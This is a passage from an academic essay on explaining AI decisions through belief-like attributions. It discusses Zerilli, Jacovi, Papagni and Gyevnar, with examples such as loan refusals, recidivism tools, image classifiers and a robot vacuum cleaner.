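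Language models have made this dispute more pressing because they produce sentences like those people use to express beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a model which completes "the first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" has only produced the words most likely to come next. On this view, an explanation should describe inputs and outputs and avoid saying that the model believes something. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2024 that language models do have internal representations of the world by the standards of several leading philosophical theories. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. If they are right about representations, "the model represents the patient as elderly" could be literally true, but supporting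 that claim would require evidence from inside the model as well as from its answers.

Attributing a belief to a model can be a useful way to summarise its behaviour, whether or not models have beliefs. In an experiment described in an earlier section, a language model misread a short program because of misleading parameter names. We could summarise this by saying that the model believed the parameter called "max" was the upper limit, which correctly predicts which other names will bring the error back. People who deny that models have beliefs can accept this prediction, and the experiment that tested it doesn't show that they are wrong.

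### When are reasons enough?

Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified. When a town council bans tall buildings, we want to know the councillors' reasons, such as a desire to protect the town's parks and a belief that the ban would do so. We don't ask for scans of their brains. If a machine takes over an official's job, Zerilli sees no reason to demand a deeper explanation of its decisions, unless the case is unusual.

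Zerilli's standard is that an explanation must be short enough for the affected person to understand and must predict the system's behaviour well. For example, researchers found that an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Zerilli describes the classifier as believing that snow indicates a wolf, and anyone who hears this can see that the reason is bad. Similarly, someone who learned that a parole system associated Hispanic heritage with crime would have grounds to challenge its decision.

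A bank that followed Zerilli could tell the applicant, "The system considers your income too low for someone with your debt and only two years in the job." To meet the second part of his standard, the bank would also have to check that this reason correctly predicts the system's outputs for similar applicants.

Zerilli suggests that people can predict even a complicated system by attributing a few such beliefs to it. He cites a 2018 study of a commercial tool that uses 137 variables to estimate whether offenders will commit another crime, and says the tool's results were predictable from age and previous convictions alone. But the study found that a simple formula using those two features predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool. Two systems can be equally accurate while making different mistakes, so this doesn't show that the formula would reproduce the tool's outputs.

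A reason can also predict a system's outputs well without being the one the system used. Zerilli considers a model that doesn't use race but does use criminal history and age, which are correlated with race. He accepts that citing race as the reason for a high-risk score would be somewhat misleading, but still finds the explanation valuable if it predicts the scores. The difference matters to a person who wants to challenge the decision, because changing the recorded race would leave the score the same. The complaint would have to be about the features that stand in for race.

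Zerilli thinks we can safely assume that models that learn from labelled examples to make one kind of prediction don't hide their real motives, because they are too simple to deceive anyone. Language models also write their own explanations, which are often inaccurate, as an earlier section showed, whether or not anything like deception is involved.

He accepts that some cases require a deeper explanation. A system may malfunction, or its stated reason may fail to predict what it does. It may also rely on a correlation that nobody understands. One medical model, for instance, associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because patients with asthma received more intensive treatment. Its users couldn't have judged its advice without knowing that.

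The earlier paper's claim that explanation methods do not provide reasons would count against even the simple cases. A bank that accepted this claim would write "an income of £30,000 lowered your score" instead of "the system considers your income too low".

### What readers fill in

However a company words an explanation, readers may add what it leaves out. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people understand behaviour through a chain of causes, in which something in the world leads an agent to represent a situation in a certain way, and that representation leads to an action. Other causes affect the result without affecting what the agent represents.

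In one example, a self-driving car misreads a 20 km/h speed sign as 50 km/h because there is dirt on its camera. It drives too fast, hits an unseen bump, leaves the road and crashes into a wall. The sign and the dirt explain why the car represented the limit as 50 km/h. The bump contributed to the crash but did not affect that representation.

Most explanation methods supply only part of such a chain. Suppose a model rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights the word "Mexican". One reader may conclude that the model is responding to a country, and another to a type of food. The two readers would then make different predictions about the model's output if the word were "Indian" or "fish".

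When an explanation describes only what the model represented, people have to guess what in the input caused that representation. If the explanation is that a model classified a cat as a carnivore because it detected whiskers, readers will probably assume that the cat's whiskers caused the detection. But the model may have misclassified blades of grass in the background as whiskers, and might do the same in a picture of an animal without whiskers.

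The applicant's counterfactual explanation has a similar gap. It identifies income as a cause and describes the alternative, but leaves out how the classifier uses income. The classifier only adds income to a score, and five years in the job would have made up for the low income. It doesn't calculate whether someone on £30,000 can afford the monthly payments, though the applicant might assume that the bank doubts this.

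Jacovi and colleagues say a complete explanation should give the whole chain, including what would have happened otherwise. The bank could write: "Your income, debt and time in the job gave you a score of 30. We approve scores of 45 or more. An extra £15,000 of income, or three more years in the job, would have raised your score to 45." This leaves the applicant much less room to imagine motives behind the decision.

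They call an explanation successful if it gives people an understanding that further observations don't contradict. They don't require strict correctness, which is rarely possible, and they recommend letting people test their understanding by trying the system on other cases. This standard's weakness is that people may never come across the case that would prove them wrong. For example, someone who had seen only pictures of cats with whiskers would have no reason to suspect that the grass mattered.

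### When the behaviour was a mistake

An explanation in terms of purpose is plainly wrong when the behaviour served none. Papagni considers it ethical to let people treat machines as if they had intentions, provided that everyone can see that they are dealing with a machine. The explanation should then guide each user to the interpretation that fits the event. Papagni distinguishes four situations, which the vacuum cleaner can illustrate:

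| Why the cleaner went to the kitchen | What the user assumes | A suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| To recharge | It went there on purpose | "The battery is low, and the docking station is in the kitchen." |
| To recharge | It is faulty | "This is not a fault. The cleaner is going to its docking station." |
| A wheel slipped | It went there on purpose | "The cleaner did not choose this route. Its left wheel is slipping." |
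| A wheel slipped | It is faulty | "Yes, the left wheel is slipping and needs cleaning." |

This is difficult to put into practice, as Papagni acknowledges. The system would have to detect its own errors and work out how the user had interpreted them.

Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that after an accident, a manufacturer could use phrases such as "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" to draw attention away from the people who designed the car. A bank could do the same by writing "the system decided to refuse your application" when an employee had entered the wrong income. The accurate explanation would be "we recorded your income incorrectly", which also lets the applicant know who has to correct it.
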